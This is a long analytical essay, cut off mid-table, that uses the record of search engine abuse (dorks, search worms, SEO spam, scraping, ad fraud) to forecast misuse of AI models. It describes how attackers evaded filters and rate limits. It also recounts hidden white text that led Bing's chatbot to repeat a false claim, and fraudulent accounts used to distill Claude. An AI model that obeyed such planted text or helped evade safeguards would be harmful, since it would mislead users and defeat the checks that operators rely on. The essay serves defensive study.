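# What the History of Search Engine Abuse Predicts About Misuse of AI Models

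## How search engines and AI models are abused, and how to compare them

A search engine collects web pages and answers a query with a ranked list of links to them. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on vast amounts of text and writes its own answer to a question or instruction. Some people use each kind of service for purposes its operator forbids. In December 2002, the security specialist Johnny Long began collecting search queries that revealed vulnerable servers and files their owners had never meant to make public, and attackers soon wrote programs to run such queries automatically. ChatGPT opened to the public only in November 2022. The history of search engine abuse can help predict how people will misuse AI models, but only to the extent that the two services can be abused in similar ways.

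### How a search engine works, and where abuse enters

Google's guide for website owners describes three stages of search: crawling, indexing and serving. In crawling, automated programs download pages. The web has no central register, so crawlers find many new pages by following links from pages they have already visited. A site owner can keep crawlers out of parts of a site with a text file called robots.txt, and crawlers usually cannot reach pages behind a login. In indexing, software analyzes the text, images and titles of each page, groups near-identical pages, picks one to represent each group and stores the results in a large database called the index. In serving, the engine finds the pages that match the user's query and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the user's language and location.

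Google does not sell higher rankings, so anyone who wants a higher ranking has to earn it or cheat. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the work of adjusting a website to rank higher, and much of it is legitimate. Black-hat SEO breaks the search engine's rules and produces SEO spam. The spam enters the engine during crawling and indexing, and it benefits the spammer when the engine ranks pages.

Google's current spam policies forbid more than a dozen practices. One is cloaking, which means showing the search engine one page, such as a travel guide, and the visitor another, such as a shop for discount drugs. Spammers also buy links, take over a school's expired web address and fill it with casino pages, or break into a working site and add their own pages. A poisoned search result is one that ranks by such means and leads the user to a scam, malware or illegal goods. Google responds by lowering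 a page's rank (demotion) or by removing the page or the whole site from the results (delisting).

Attackers type dork queries into the search box to find websites they might attack. These queries use operators, short commands that narrow a search and also have everyday uses. A school that wants to know which of its PDF files the public can find might type `site:example.org filetype:pdf`. The first part limits the search to one website and the second to one file format. Google's overview of search operators suggests a similar check for spam in a site's own comment pages. Dork queries use the same operators on other people's sites. Many web programs print their name and version number on every page, so a search for the wording of a version with a known flaw returns a list of possible targets.

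The text of such a query does not show whether a site owner, a hired security tester or a thief typed it. A strict query classifier, the software that labels searches as abusive or acceptable, will therefore produce many false positives, which are legitimate searches labeled as abuse. Searches for illegal material use plainer words but raise the same difficulty. A journalist and a buyer may type the same thing, and the engine gives either one a link to a page that somebody else hosts.

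Automated scraping is abusive because of its volume. Programs send queries in bulk and copy the results, often for resale. Google's spam policies forbid automated queries without permission, even those that only check where a site ranks. The usual defense is a rate limit, which caps how many requests one address or account may make in a given time. Google has also sued SerpApi over scraping. *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* (DeLaine Prado, 2025) accuses the company of disguising its bots under false and constantly changing names. The judge has since dismissed the complaint twice. According to *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026), the second ruling was about whether Google had alleged enough facts under US copyright law. The judge did not decide whether the scraping is lawful and gave Google until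 November 30, 2026 to amend its complaint.

### How a model service works, and where abuse enters

A model service takes more steps than a search engine to handle a request. The user usually signs in to an account and types a prompt. As Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, the service joins the prompt to a pre-prompt, a fixed set of instructions about which kinds of answer to give and avoid. Many services also search the web, attach the matching pages and have the model base its answer on them. The model then writes the answer and the service sends it to the user.

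Developers place safeguards at several points along this chain. They train models to refuse some requests, classifiers can block a prompt or an answer, and staff watch accounts for suspicious patterns afterwards. Any one of these may fail, so developers combine them. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

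An AI model's prompt is the counterpart of a search engine's search box. Someone who would once have searched for a vulnerable website or for forbidden instructions can now ask a model to help with the break-in or provide the instructions. Researchers use controlled tests to study uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with web search.

Accounts play the same role in the abuse of AI models that internet addresses play in search engine scraping. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the clearest example. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic accused the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.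 The sample prompt that Anthropic published is an ordinary request for careful data analysis. The campaign was recognizable only because slight variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and similar technical evidence, and in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. These claims come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies.

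The web pages an AI model retrieves are a very close counterpart to a search engine's index. *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (Schneier and Donath, 2024) describes how the computer scientist Mark Riedl put a note on his website asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. He wrote it in white text on a white background so that people would not see it, and for a while Bing's chatbot described him that way. Google lists white text on a white background as an example of hidden-text abuse, and its definition of spam now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. The wider practice of shaping web content so that such answers cite or recommend it is called generative engine optimization. Like SEO, it has honest and dishonest forms.

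People can also use AI models to abuse search engines. Spammers can have a model write thousands of pages and push them into search results, which Google forbids as "scaled content abuse".

### A working scheme of five stages

Abuse of new products often follows a rough course, and criminologists described it before most of the search record existed. Ekblom, in *Future Imperfect*, an article from the winter of 2001/02, gave the example of mobile phones. Manufacturers designed them without crime in mind, a "crime harvest" followed (the phrase comes from his colleague Ken Pease), and attempts to add security came afterwards. From then on, in Ekblom's account, offenders and preventers answer each other's moves in an arms race. The life cycle used in the coming sections extends this idea to five stages:

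1. Discovery: someone finds an abusive use of a service, and others copy it by hand.
2. Automation: software does the same thing at scale, so that each abuser needs less skill and time.
3. Defense: the operator, a court or a legislature puts up a barrier.
4. Adaptation: abusers change their method, tool or provider to get around it.
5. Lasting remainder: the abuse settles at a level that defenders tolerate or cannot lower at a price they accept.

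This scheme is a provisional way to sort evidence. The history of SEO spam, as Schneier and Donath tell it, fits it well. Early search engines relied on keywords, so scammers hid misleading keywords in their pages. Google then developed PageRank, which rates a page by the number and quality of the sites that link to it. Scammers responded with link farms, which are networks of sites that exist only to link to other sites, and by posting links in comment sections. Google's policies still forbid both hidden text and fake links. But it is easy to find one history that fits a scheme, and the policies do not show how common either practice still is.

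The scheme's order of stages may not hold for AI models, because developers put some defenses in place before a product reaches the public. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts in April 2024, it blocked a wider range of prompts and answers for them from the first day, as Willison noted in *Start using ChatGPT instantly*. Ekblom thought this kind of anticipation was the best response to crime, far better than reacting after a wave of it. If it works for AI models, the automation stage might stay small.

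He also warned that forecasts based on past trends can be upset by developments that nothing in the past pointed to. His article opened with surprises, including a universal socket spanner, sold by mail order, that could grip the unusually shaped bolts used in public buildings to stop thieves. It defeated that whole security strategy at once. A new model, or a new way of using one, might defeat an AI safeguard just as suddenly.

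### Four yardsticks for a defense

Whether a defense worked depends on which of four outcomes one measures. Abuse volume is the number of abusive queries, prompts, accounts or spam results on the service itself. Difficulty for the abuser is the money, time and skill that abuse takes once the defense is in place. Displacement is abuse that moves to another tool, provider or method when one closes. Harm to victims includes stolen passwords, lost money and infected computers.

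Most studies measure only the first, because the operator of a service has its own logs but not data from rival services or victims. *Searching the Searchers with SearchAudit*, by John, Yu and colleagues, used a search engine's logs to expand a set of 500 known malicious queries, and found another 4 million distinct malicious queries and thousands of vulnerable websites. The queries also led the researchers to phishing attacks from more than 400 web domains, which had captured the passwords of many Windows Live Messenger users. Most log studies provide less evidence about victims, and a count of queries alone would not have shown whether anyone was harmed.

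Displacement can make a defense look more effective than it is. Suppose that all abuse of some type happens on one service, that a defense there removes a share *r* of it, and that a share *d* of the removed abuse moves elsewhere. Total abuse then falls by *r*(1 − *d*). If *r* is 80 percent and *d* is 75 percent, the operator's logs show an 80 percent drop, but total abuse falls by only 20 percent. Harm falls by the same 20 percent only if the displaced abuse does as much damage as it did on the original service.

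The accounts behind the distillation campaigns are a milder example of the problem. The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The number of banned accounts would therefore be a poor measure of how much copying Anthropic prevented. The bans may still have mattered by the second yardstick, because every replacement account costs the reseller something.

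None of the four measures counts false positives, meaning legitimate requests that are blocked, so these need to be counted separately. A classifier that blocked every query containing an operator would sharply reduce the volume of dork queries, but it would also stop the school from checking its own PDF files.

### Differences that could break the comparison

In the table below, "up" means more misuse of models, or longer-lasting misuse, than one would expect from the search record alone, and "down" means less. The table shows only the direction of each effect. Its strength has to be judged from the evidence in later sections.

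| Difference | Push on the forecast | What could weaken the push |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine points to existing pages; a model writes new material | Up: the user gets a finished product, and there is no page to delist | The provider can check an answer before sending it |
| Search is mostly anonymous; model services have accounts and payment | Down: the provider can trace, charge and ban | Use without an account; fake and resold accounts |
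| An engine can delist a page; knowledge in a model is hard to remove | Up: a larger lasting remainder | Delisting leaves the page online too |
| Open-weight models run outside any provider's control | Up: more displacement | They trail the best closed models |
| Website owners can fix what a dork finds; most model misuse has no such owner | Up: one effective remedy is missing | Owners can still patch software that someone attacks with a model's help |

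Schneier and Donath give the example of fixing a broken headlight. A search engine returns links to pages and videos, while a model gives the instructions. A model likewise saves an abuser the work of finding pages and judging which to trust, and it may produce text that nobody has published and no blocklist contains. However, a search engine cannot see what a user does after clicking a result, while every word of a hosted model's answer passes through the provider's systems.

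Accounts should make abusing AI models riskier than abusing search engines, but the difference is smaller than it looks. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, people can use ChatGPT without an account, except in European countries other than the UK. Someone who has been banned, or who fears a ban, can still use whatever the signed-out version offers.

Machine unlearning is the research field concerned with removing knowledge from a model. It is needed partly because a model may repeat someone's personal details after that person has withdrawn them from the web, as Sadeddine and colleagues point out. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish true removal from "behavioral suppression", which blocks an output but may leave the information recoverable. Tests cannot yet show which of the two a method has achieved. *Forget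 What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, warns that passing current benchmarks does not prove the information can never be recovered, and recommends using access control as well as unlearning.

Delisting, however, is also suppression, because the page stays on the web and people can still reach it through a direct link or another search engine. The harder problem with models may be that a fact spread across their parameters has no equivalent of the page address that a search engine can remove from its list.

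An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, distinguishes open from closed models by how much control the developer keeps. The developer of a closed model can see who is using it for what and can restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Search has no close equivalent, because an abuser blocked by one engine must turn to another company's engine, which has its own rules and logs.

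The *International AI Safety Report* said in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, a safeguard on a closed service may delay access to a given level of ability by some months but not prevent it. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report's 2026 edition adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

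Website owners helped defend against dork queries because they could fix the flaws those queries found. An owner can install an update, put the page behind a login or block the crawler, although blocking alone is a weak fix because robots.txt is public and an attacker can read it to find the paths it hides. Once the owner has repaired the flaw, the dork is useless on every search engine, so the abuse cannot move to a competitor. A fraudulent letter written by a model has no comparable flaw to fix, and its target can only learn to distrust it. Break-ins are the exception. When someone uses a model to find a hole in a program, the program still has a maintainer, who can defend it by patching faster than the attacker can search.

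## Query and server logs on dork queries

A dork query can leave a record in two places. The search engine logs the words, the time and the internet address the query came from. If the searcher clicked a result, browsers in the 2000s usually passed the search words to the website, which logged them too. A search engine's log covers a huge number of searches but seldom shows what happened next, while a website's log can show that a break-in followed, but only on that site. Most of the evidence in both kinds of log dates from 2004 to 2013.

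### From a hobby list to search worms

Johnny Long first used "googledork" for a person foolish enough to leave private material where Google could find it. "Dork" later came to mean the query. Long offered his collection of queries to defenders, and his *Google Hacking for Penetration Testers* (2005) taught the method to people whom companies hire to attack their own systems. The timeline in Bishop Fox's *Pulp Google Hacking* (2012) dates the first version of SiteDigger, an automated scanning program from the security company Foundstone, to May 27, 2004, less than a year and a half after Long began his collection.

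Two months later, on July 26, 2004, a worm called MyDoom.O began to use search engines as well. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Provos, McClain and Wang (2006), who all worked at Google, described the outbreak in *Search Worms*. MyDoom.O arrived as an e-mail attachment. When opened, it collected the e-mail addresses on that computer and searched Google, Lycos, Yahoo and AltaVista for more addresses at the same organizations. It infected about 60,000 computers in less than eight hours, and at the peak those computers attempted more than 30,000 Google searches per second. According to eWeek, people had intermittent trouble reaching the big search engines that day, and service began to recover in the afternoon, after the engines had blocked the worm's searches.

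MyDoom.O looked for people to e-mail, and each infection still required somebody to open the attachment. Santy, which appeared on December 20, 2004, spread without any human action. It used Google to find sites running phpBB, a popular program for discussion forums, broke in through a flaw in that program, installed itself and started searching again from the new machine. It also connected each machine to a chat channel through which its operator could give orders.

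Santy was much smaller than MyDoom.O. Its three earliest variants each reached about 4,000 internet addresses. But Santy lasted longer, because most site owners did not notice the break-in and left the flaw open. Google's researchers were still collecting new variants in May 2006. The median variant differed from its closest relative by 264 lines of code, and the most common changes were to the search queries and the server that supplied the worm's files. The first four stages of the life cycle, from Long's list to worms that changed their searches when Google blocked them, therefore took about two years.

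### Blocking by address, by wording and by results

Google's first defense was to show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, to addresses that sent too many unusual queries. If an address kept searching without solving the puzzle, Google could collect its queries as samples of the worm's wording.

A second defense used those samples to look for text that the worm's queries had in common. For one Santy variant in 2005, Provos and colleagues compared about a million bad queries with ten million ordinary ones from the day before. The slowest step took about 25 minutes on a cluster of 85 machines. The best-known pattern from that run matched about 75 percent of the bad queries and none of the ordinary ones.

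That is a good score for a query classifier, but it did not hold for long. A search worm can change every word of its query and still get nearly the same list of sites, whereas other worms have to send particular data to exploit a flaw, so part of their traffic stays the same. Some attackers' programs took their search terms live from the chat channel, so the operator could replace a blocked query at once.

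Provos and colleagues therefore proposed to judge a search by its results. While indexing the web, the engine would mark each page that sat on a server with a known flaw. Suppose a search returns *n* results, of which *e* carry the mark, from *h* different servers. The engine treats the search as a worm's if

*e*/*n* ≥ α and *h* ≥ β,

and then removes the marked pages before showing the rest. They suggested values of 0.3 to 0.7 for α and 3 to 10 for β. With α at 0.5 and β at 5, a search whose 50 results include 30 marked pages and come from 20 servers would return only the other 20 results. A school that searches only its own site has *h* = 1 and still sees everything. The method ignores wording, so rephrasing does not help the attacker. However, it works only after the engine has learned of the flaw, and it leaves the flaw in place for anyone who finds the site another way.

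Blocking most of a worm's searches can also do more damage than blocking none. Provos and colleagues simulated one Santy variant thirty times with and without a defense that stopped most of the infected machines from searching. Without the defense, the worm kept attacking the same highly ranked sites, and every attack made the victim download the worm's files again from a single server, which soon became overloaded and stopped the spread. With the defense, the blocked machines caused no more downloads, the server kept running and the worm infected twice as many systems. Google would have received fewer queries even though more websites were harmed, but this result depends on that worm's clumsy design.

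These defenses also blocked legitimate users. Google's *The reason behind the "We're sorry..." message* (2007) explained the block page and attributed it to infected computers, aggressive rank-checking tools and search worms. Many of the comments below it came from people who ran networks on which thousands of users shared one or a few addresses. One administrator, with about 15,000 users behind a group of shared servers, said the message affected all of them from time to time. Another, with about 2,500 users, had redirected all Google traffic to MSN. Angry people are more likely to comment, so the thread can't be used to estimate how often Google blocked legitimate users, but it does show that blocking can displace them.

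Some false positives came from the wording of the search. In a statement that Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, Google admitted that an ordinary search could match a worm's pattern, and advised users to add another keyword. Worm writers did much the same thing. Other false positives depended on what the user had done before. In *am i a robot*, a 2008 Microsoft blog post, a software tester described setting off a search site's "robot detector" during an evening of research, though the same search went through from another computer.

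### Website logs and repeat break-ins

Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton studied websites that attackers had broken into for phishing, in which a criminal puts up a fake page, such as a bank's, to collect passwords. *Evil Searching*, a 2009 post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of security researchers at Cambridge, summarizes the work. About three quarters of the phishing attacks used other people's hacked machines. On 2,486 of the sites, the owner had left reports from a visitor-statistics program called Webalizer open to the public. The reports listed the search terms that had brought visitors.

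Moore and Clayton sorted the search terms by hand and found 204 sites with searches that only an intruder, or perhaps a researcher, would have much reason to type. Clayton's lecture slides, *Searching for evil, and what we find* (2009), break these down by type. Searches for software with a known flaw led to 126 of the sites, searches for phishing pages that someone else had already planted led to 56, and searches for "shells", the control programs that intruders leave behind, led to 47. Some sites drew more than one type.

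The timing suggests that the searches led to the break-ins. In 25 cases, intruders broke into a site twice and the researchers had daily statistics from after the first attack. The telltale search came before the day of the second attack in 4 cases, on the same day in 20 and afterwards in one. Daily totals cannot show which came first within a day, but the search and the attack are very unlikely to have fallen on the same day by chance in 20 of 25 cases.

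Moore and Clayton concluded that dork queries triggered at least 18 percent of website break-ins. Since 204 of 2,486 sites is only about 8 percent, the 18 percent presumably refers to a smaller group of sites with good enough records. The figure is also a minimum because a program that copies the results page without clicking on anything leaves no search terms in the website's log.

Sites that attackers had found by searching also suffered more repeat attacks. Nearly half of them hosted another phishing page within six months. Clayton gives the fairer comparison, which is with other sites that had public Webalizer pages:

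| Group of phishing sites | Attacked again within 4 weeks | Within 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All sites studied | 9% | 19% |
| Sites with public Webalizer pages | 15% | 33% |
| – with telltale searches | 19% | 48% |
| – without them | 14% | 29% |

Owners who leave visitor statistics open may be careless about other things, and the second row supports this. Among sites with open statistics, those with telltale searches still had about 1.7 times the repeat-attack rate of the others over 24 weeks. Clayton attributes this to owners deleting the fake page but leaving the flaw, which let the next attacker find the same site with the same kind of search. The searches may also just mark the sites with the worst software, which would be attractive targets anyway.

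In the full paper, Moore and Clayton considered remedies that included taking version details off web pages, having defenders run the searches first and warn site owners, and refusing to answer such searches. They also found that sites listed on PhishTank, a public list of phishing pages, had slightly fewer repeat attacks than unlisted sites. The list could have helped criminals find weak sites, but helping to get sites fixed seems to have mattered more.

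### SearchAudit, step by step

The website logs left open how many such searches there were. John and colleagues had access to the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing (called Live Search until 2009), in samples of about two billion page views for each of three months: February 2009, December 2009 and January 2010. The 500 queries from which their system, SearchAudit, started came from a hacker website. On the February logs it worked as follows:

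1. Look for exact matches. Of the 500 seed queries, 122 appeared in the logs, and 174 addresses had sent them.
2. Collect every other query that those addresses sent on the same day. The one-day limit matters because internet providers reassign addresses. The researchers also removed addresses that many people seemed to share, which they recognized by a high volume and a large overlap with searches popular in the same region.
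3. Turn the collected queries into regular expressions, which are patterns that match many strings at once. A pattern can fix the wording that identifies a program and allow any country code after it. SearchAudit discarded patterns so general that they would also match ordinary searches.
4. Search the logs again with the patterns, treat everything they match as new seeds, and repeat the process once.

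| Stage, February 2009 | Distinct queries | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches with the seeds | 122 | 174 |
| After collecting the addresses' other queries | 800 | 264 |
| After matching with patterns | 3,560 | 1,001 |
| After one loop back | 542,505 | 39,969 |

The researchers stopped after one loop because a second and third added only about 1,300 addresses. Across all three months they found 4 million distinct queries from over 40,000 addresses, but that count partly measures how hard attackers were trying to vary their searches. Nearly all of the distinct queries came from December 2009, when one set of attackers added a random dictionary word to each search instead of paging through the results. Total malicious searches were lower that month than in February, at 5.8 million against 9 million.

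That habit is also why a fixed blacklist fails. In the February logs, a list of the 500 published queries would have caught 122 of the 542,505 that SearchAudit found. Some queries also appeared in the logs months before anyone posted them on the hacker site. Patterns did much better. Using only the 100 matched seeds that had appeared before 2009, SearchAudit still recovered the 22 that appeared later. With a random quarter of the seeds, it recovered 88.5 percent. But patterns also go out of date, and John and colleagues expected to keep adding new seeds.

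Nobody had labeled the millions of queries as malicious, so the researchers checked whether they looked automated. Of the queries that SearchAudit caught, 98.8 percent came without cookies, the small files a site uses to recognize a returning browser, compared with 2.7 percent of ordinary searches. Almost none led to a click. This is good evidence that programs sent the queries, but weaker evidence that their purpose was malicious. In *A Large-scale Study of Automated Web Search Traffic* (2008), which covered one day of searches, Buehrer, Stokes and Chellapilla judged most automated searching to be benign, citing examples such as programs that check where a client's website ranks. The cookie test is also partly circular, because John and colleagues had used cookies to choose how strict their patterns should be. They noted, too, that a bot can easily be made to accept cookies and click on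 links.

Better evidence came from what the searches found and who sent them. The researchers sampled 5,000 of the queries and collected the sites they returned. About 5 percent of the domains were on blacklists of phishing or malware sites, a much higher share than for other kinds of website. They also tested 14,500 of the returned URLs by adding a stray quotation mark, and 12 percent returned a database error, a strong sign of an exploitable flaw. They then checked the IP addresses that had searched for forums to spam. Project Honey Pot, a network of decoy websites, had already caught about 12 percent of them, compared with 0.5 percent of IP addresses that sent ordinary searches.

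### How much a rate limit costs an attacker

About 10 percent of the IP addresses sent 90 percent of the malicious queries that SearchAudit found, so a search engine could apparently stop most of these queries by slowing down a few thousand heavy users. Most attackers searched every second or two. The average gap between their searches was about 7 seconds, compared with more than two and a half hours for ordinary users.

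A few attackers, however, waited about 3 minutes between queries. One query every 7 seconds comes to about 12,300 a day, and one every 3 minutes comes to 480. If a rate limit forces an attacker from the faster pace to the slower one, the attacker needs about 26 addresses to send as many queries as before. This raises the attacker's cost about 26 times if addresses are expensive, but hardly at all if the attacker controls a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that other people pay for.

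Attackers did begin to send fewer searches from each address. In February 2009, more than 80 percent of the searches for forums to spam came from addresses that sent thousands of queries each. By January 2010 that share was below 20 percent. Over the same period the number of forum searches fell by about 90 percent, from 5.8 million to under 0.6 million, while the number of addresses rose from about 22,500 to 31,000. John and colleagues do not say whether Bing's defenses caused the change. If they did, the fall in volume was a success, but the remaining searches had become much harder to detect by examining one address at a time.

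Two other systems from overlapping groups of researchers looked for that quieter traffic. *SBotMiner* (2010), by Yu, Xie and Ke, searched for groups of addresses that behaved alike, since the individual addresses in such a group don't stand out. In samples from two months it found more than 123 million page views by bots, 3.8 percent of all traffic. *Intention and Origination* (2013), by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, sorted bot queries on Bing by purpose with a system called SBotScope. Searches for vulnerabilities made up 33 percent of these queries, and attempts to harvest account information another 11 percent. If both the 3.8 and 33 percent shares held at the same time, roughly one search in eighty came from a bot looking for vulnerabilities. The two studies used different data and methods, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

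In one 16-day period, SBotScope counted 8.2 million botnet computers and 13,364 data center machines sending searches. If each botnet computer sent just one query a day, together they would match about 660 machines each searching every 7 seconds around the clock. A per-address limit could not stop that without blocking everyone. Even a cap of 480 queries a day would be too strict for a company with 5,000 employees behind one address, because the company would reach it before one employee in ten had searched once.

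Even a clear violation of a rate limit does not show what the user was trying to do. Buehrer and colleagues describe a user who searched about every 7 seconds from midnight until 6 a.m. and about every 30 seconds for the rest of the day, making about 4,500 queries in all. The pace is just like that of SearchAudit's average attacker, but the user was probably a tool for checking search rankings.

### Changing the website instead of the search

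Website owners can make many dorks useless without help from the search engine. Zhang, Notani and Gu, in *Characterizing Google Hacking*, studied 2,101 dorks from the largest public collection, which grew out of Long's list. They estimated in 2014 that changing a few words on the affected pages would defeat 65.5 percent of such attacks. Of the 997 dorks they could match to entries in a standard catalogue of software flaws, only about 10 percent concerned a flaw published in the same year as the dork. The rest were for older flaws, which stayed useful because many owners had not installed the fix, so patching quickly mattered more than keeping new flaws secret.

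Some owners removed the telltale words. Toffalini, Abbà and colleagues, in *Google Dorks* (2016), sorted all 5,143 entries in the collection by what they looked for. Dorks for a program's printed name and version fell from almost 60 percent of new entries in 2010 to around 20 percent in 2015. Dorks for web addresses replaced them, because a program's folder names appear in the address of every page and most owners cannot change them. This is another example of adaptation, although a public list shows only which dorks people chose to publish, not how often anyone used them.

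Toffalini and colleagues built a defense that runs on the web server. It uses a random string, different for every site, to scramble the part of each address that comes from the site's software, and it uses standard redirects to make search engines store the scrambled version. Visitors can still use the site, and the software needs no changes. The researchers protected two test sites, and dorks for the usual addresses no longer found them on Google, Bing, AOL, Yandex or Rambler.

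They also attacked their own idea with a program that built queries from ordinary words in a website template, using no operators or product names. Depending on the template, 74 to 94 percent of the sites returned ran the intended software. Such a query looks like any other search, so a query classifier would have great difficulty flagging it. To counter this, they put invisible characters at random places inside the template's words. People see no difference, but a search for the normal spelling no longer matched the page on the four engines they tested.

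Neither trick repairs the flaw. An attacker can still use a specialist engine that indexes the underlying code of pages, or crawl the web directly. Toffalini and colleagues accepted this but argued that both routes take more resources and reach fewer sites. They also assumed that site owners would install the defense, but the owners who most need it are probably those who have not installed security updates.

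### Advertisers with accounts and payment cards

Searchers needed no account, so an engine could block an IP address but not ban a person. Advertisers need an account and a means of payment. In *Exploring the Dynamics of Search Advertiser Fraud* (2017), DeBlasio, Guha and colleagues used more than two years of Bing's internal records to study advertisers who sold things such as counterfeit goods and fake technical support, or who paid with stolen cards.

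Requiring advertisers to register did not keep fraudsters off Bing. More than a third of new advertiser accounts were fraudulent, rising to more than half by the end of the study. But the median fraudulent account lasted less than a day, and 35 percent of closures came before the account had shown any ads. Of the accounts that showed ads, most were closed within eight hours and 90 percent within four days. Fraudulent activity that Bing detected within 90 days nearly halved over the study period, and in most countries well under 2 percent of searches showed a fraudulent ad.

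These figures count only the fraud that Bing caught and shut down. To allow for this, DeBlasio and colleagues used old data, which gave Bing time to find the slower cases, but they still thought their totals might be too low by a factor of two or more. Even by this count, fraud cost Microsoft millions of dollars a month.

The fraudulent advertisers who survived were few and skilled, and the top 10 percent of fraudulent advertisers received more than 95 percent of the clicks on fraudulent ads. These top advertisers behaved much like honest ones, and the biggest paid their bills over long periods. Criminals could also buy verified accounts cheaply or take over real ones. Speed checks caught many small offenders but missed the top advertisers, and DeBlasio and colleagues expected little further gain from better detection of unusual behavior.

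In the first quarter of the study's second year, 14 fraudulent advertisers each spent more than $100,000 on Bing. Eleven of them sold technical support, often by persuading people to pay hundreds of dollars for one phone call. Bing had only forbidden such advertisers from pretending to be part of another company. When it banned all ads for third-party support, fraudulent spending in that category collapsed. The researchers saw no other measure with as large an effect in two years. The ban must also have shut out some honest repair businesses, but the study did not measure this. An outright ban suits cases where a company can give up a whole category of business, and Bing could not have banned searches for software in the same way.

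### Dorking in 2025 and 2026

Google has since retired some of the tools that dorks relied on, including the `cache:` operator, which it ended in 2024. That operator let people read Google's stored copy of a page without contacting the site. The operators that limit a search to one website or file type still work, and Google still explains them to site owners.

Google has greatly tightened its defenses against automated searching. Since January 2025 it has required browsers to run JavaScript, a programming language for web pages, before it shows any results, so a scraper now has to run something close to a full browser. In September 2025 Google also stopped honoring a setting in the search URL that returned 100 results on one page. Santy's queries in 2005 had asked for 50 or 100 results at a time. With ten results per page instead of 100, each IP address can collect only a tenth as many results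 under the same rate limit. Google's complaint against SerpApi in December 2025 suggests that large commercial scrapers found ways around these measures.

People who type a few dorks by hand hardly notice any of this. In the summer of 2025, people limited an ordinary Google search to the web address that ChatGPT used for shared conversations and found thousands of these conversations, some with very personal details. The users had ticked a box that made the conversations discoverable, but many had apparently not understood what it meant. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and worked with search engines to remove the pages from their results.

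## Repeated crawls of search results on SEO spam

Only a search engine can read its own query logs, so outside researchers study SEO spam by crawling search results. Their programs run the same list of searches every day or every few weeks, open the results and record where each one leads. Repeated crawls can show what share of the results spammers hold and for how long, but they cover only the searches on the list and do not show how many people clicked.

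### How spammers get a page to the top

A new page selling fake handbags has few links pointing to it, so it has almost no chance of ranking well. Some spammers get links by buying or trading them, building link farms, or hiding them in small widgets that other people install on their own sites, all of which Google forbids. Other spammers exploit the reputation of a site that already ranks well, usually by hacking it.

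Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, described how this worked in 2010 and 2011. The attacker looked for a well-ranked site running an outdated version of WordPress, a popular publishing program, or of phpBB, the forum program that the Santy worm had attacked six years earlier. Code planted on the server then answered each request in one of three ways:

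- Google's crawler received the original page with links to the attacker's other sites mixed in.
- A visitor who had clicked on a search result for a drug went to an online pharmacy, often by way of one or more intermediate sites.
- Everyone else, including the site's owner, saw the normal page.

The code recognized the crawler by the name it sent when requesting a page, and likely buyers by the search words that browsers passed on at the time. Many site owners never noticed, because they rarely reached their own site by searching for pills. People in the trade call a page that ranks in search results and then sends visitors elsewhere a doorway.

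Spammers kept refining this form of cloaking. *Juice*, by Wang, Savage and Voelker, reconstructed two years of changes to the software behind a network of hacked sites it called GR. In September 2010 the network's operator stopped relying on the crawler's stated name, which a researcher can fake, and began checking whether the visitor's internet address belonged to Google. *Search + Seizure*, by Wang, Der and colleagues, found that a few years later sellers of counterfeit goods were often sending the same page to everybody. A script on the page opened the shop in a frame that covered the whole browser window, so a crawler that did not run the script saw only the keyword-stuffed text underneath. To catch this trick, a search engine has to load pages in something close to a full browser, the same burden that Google imposed on scrapers in 2025.

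### Drug searches from 2010 to 2013

Unlicensed pharmacies particularly needed black-hat SEO because Google, which paid $500 million to settle a US case over pharmacy advertising, no longer sold them ads. Leontiadis and colleagues started with one search, "no prescription vicodin". Posing as a crawler, they visited the hacked sites it returned, collected the search phrases planted there, and repeated the process until they had 218 queries. Every day their program fetched the top 64 results for each query, nearly 14,000 links, and followed them to see which led to a different website. Because a list grown from one search might have captured the work of only one gang, the researchers compared it with searches for 9,000 prescription drugs and found its coverage adequate.

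Over nine months in 2010 and 2011, about a third of the results came from more than 7,000 hacked hosts that sent visitors to a few hundred pharmacies. In the first six months, the results included only nine pharmacies that the verification service LegitScript had approved, although its list was probably incomplete. The median infection lasted 46 days, and 16 percent of the hacked sites stayed infected throughout the study. Infections lasted longest on university sites and others with a high reputation, which were also the most useful to spammers.

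Some searchers wanted drugs without a prescription, so the spam was relevant to them. But 75 of the 218 queries were for information, such as "prozac side effects", and in later data redirects to pharmacies dominated those results too.

The later data come from Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014), in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, who extended the record to September 2013. The share of results that redirected to another site rose from about 30 percent in late 2010 to nearly 60 percent in late 2012, and then fell. During that time Google and the browser makers made several changes that could have hurt the spammers:

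| Change | Date | Share of results that redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Google demotes low-quality sites | February 2011 | Down 2.3 points within a month, then up 15.5 points between April and June |
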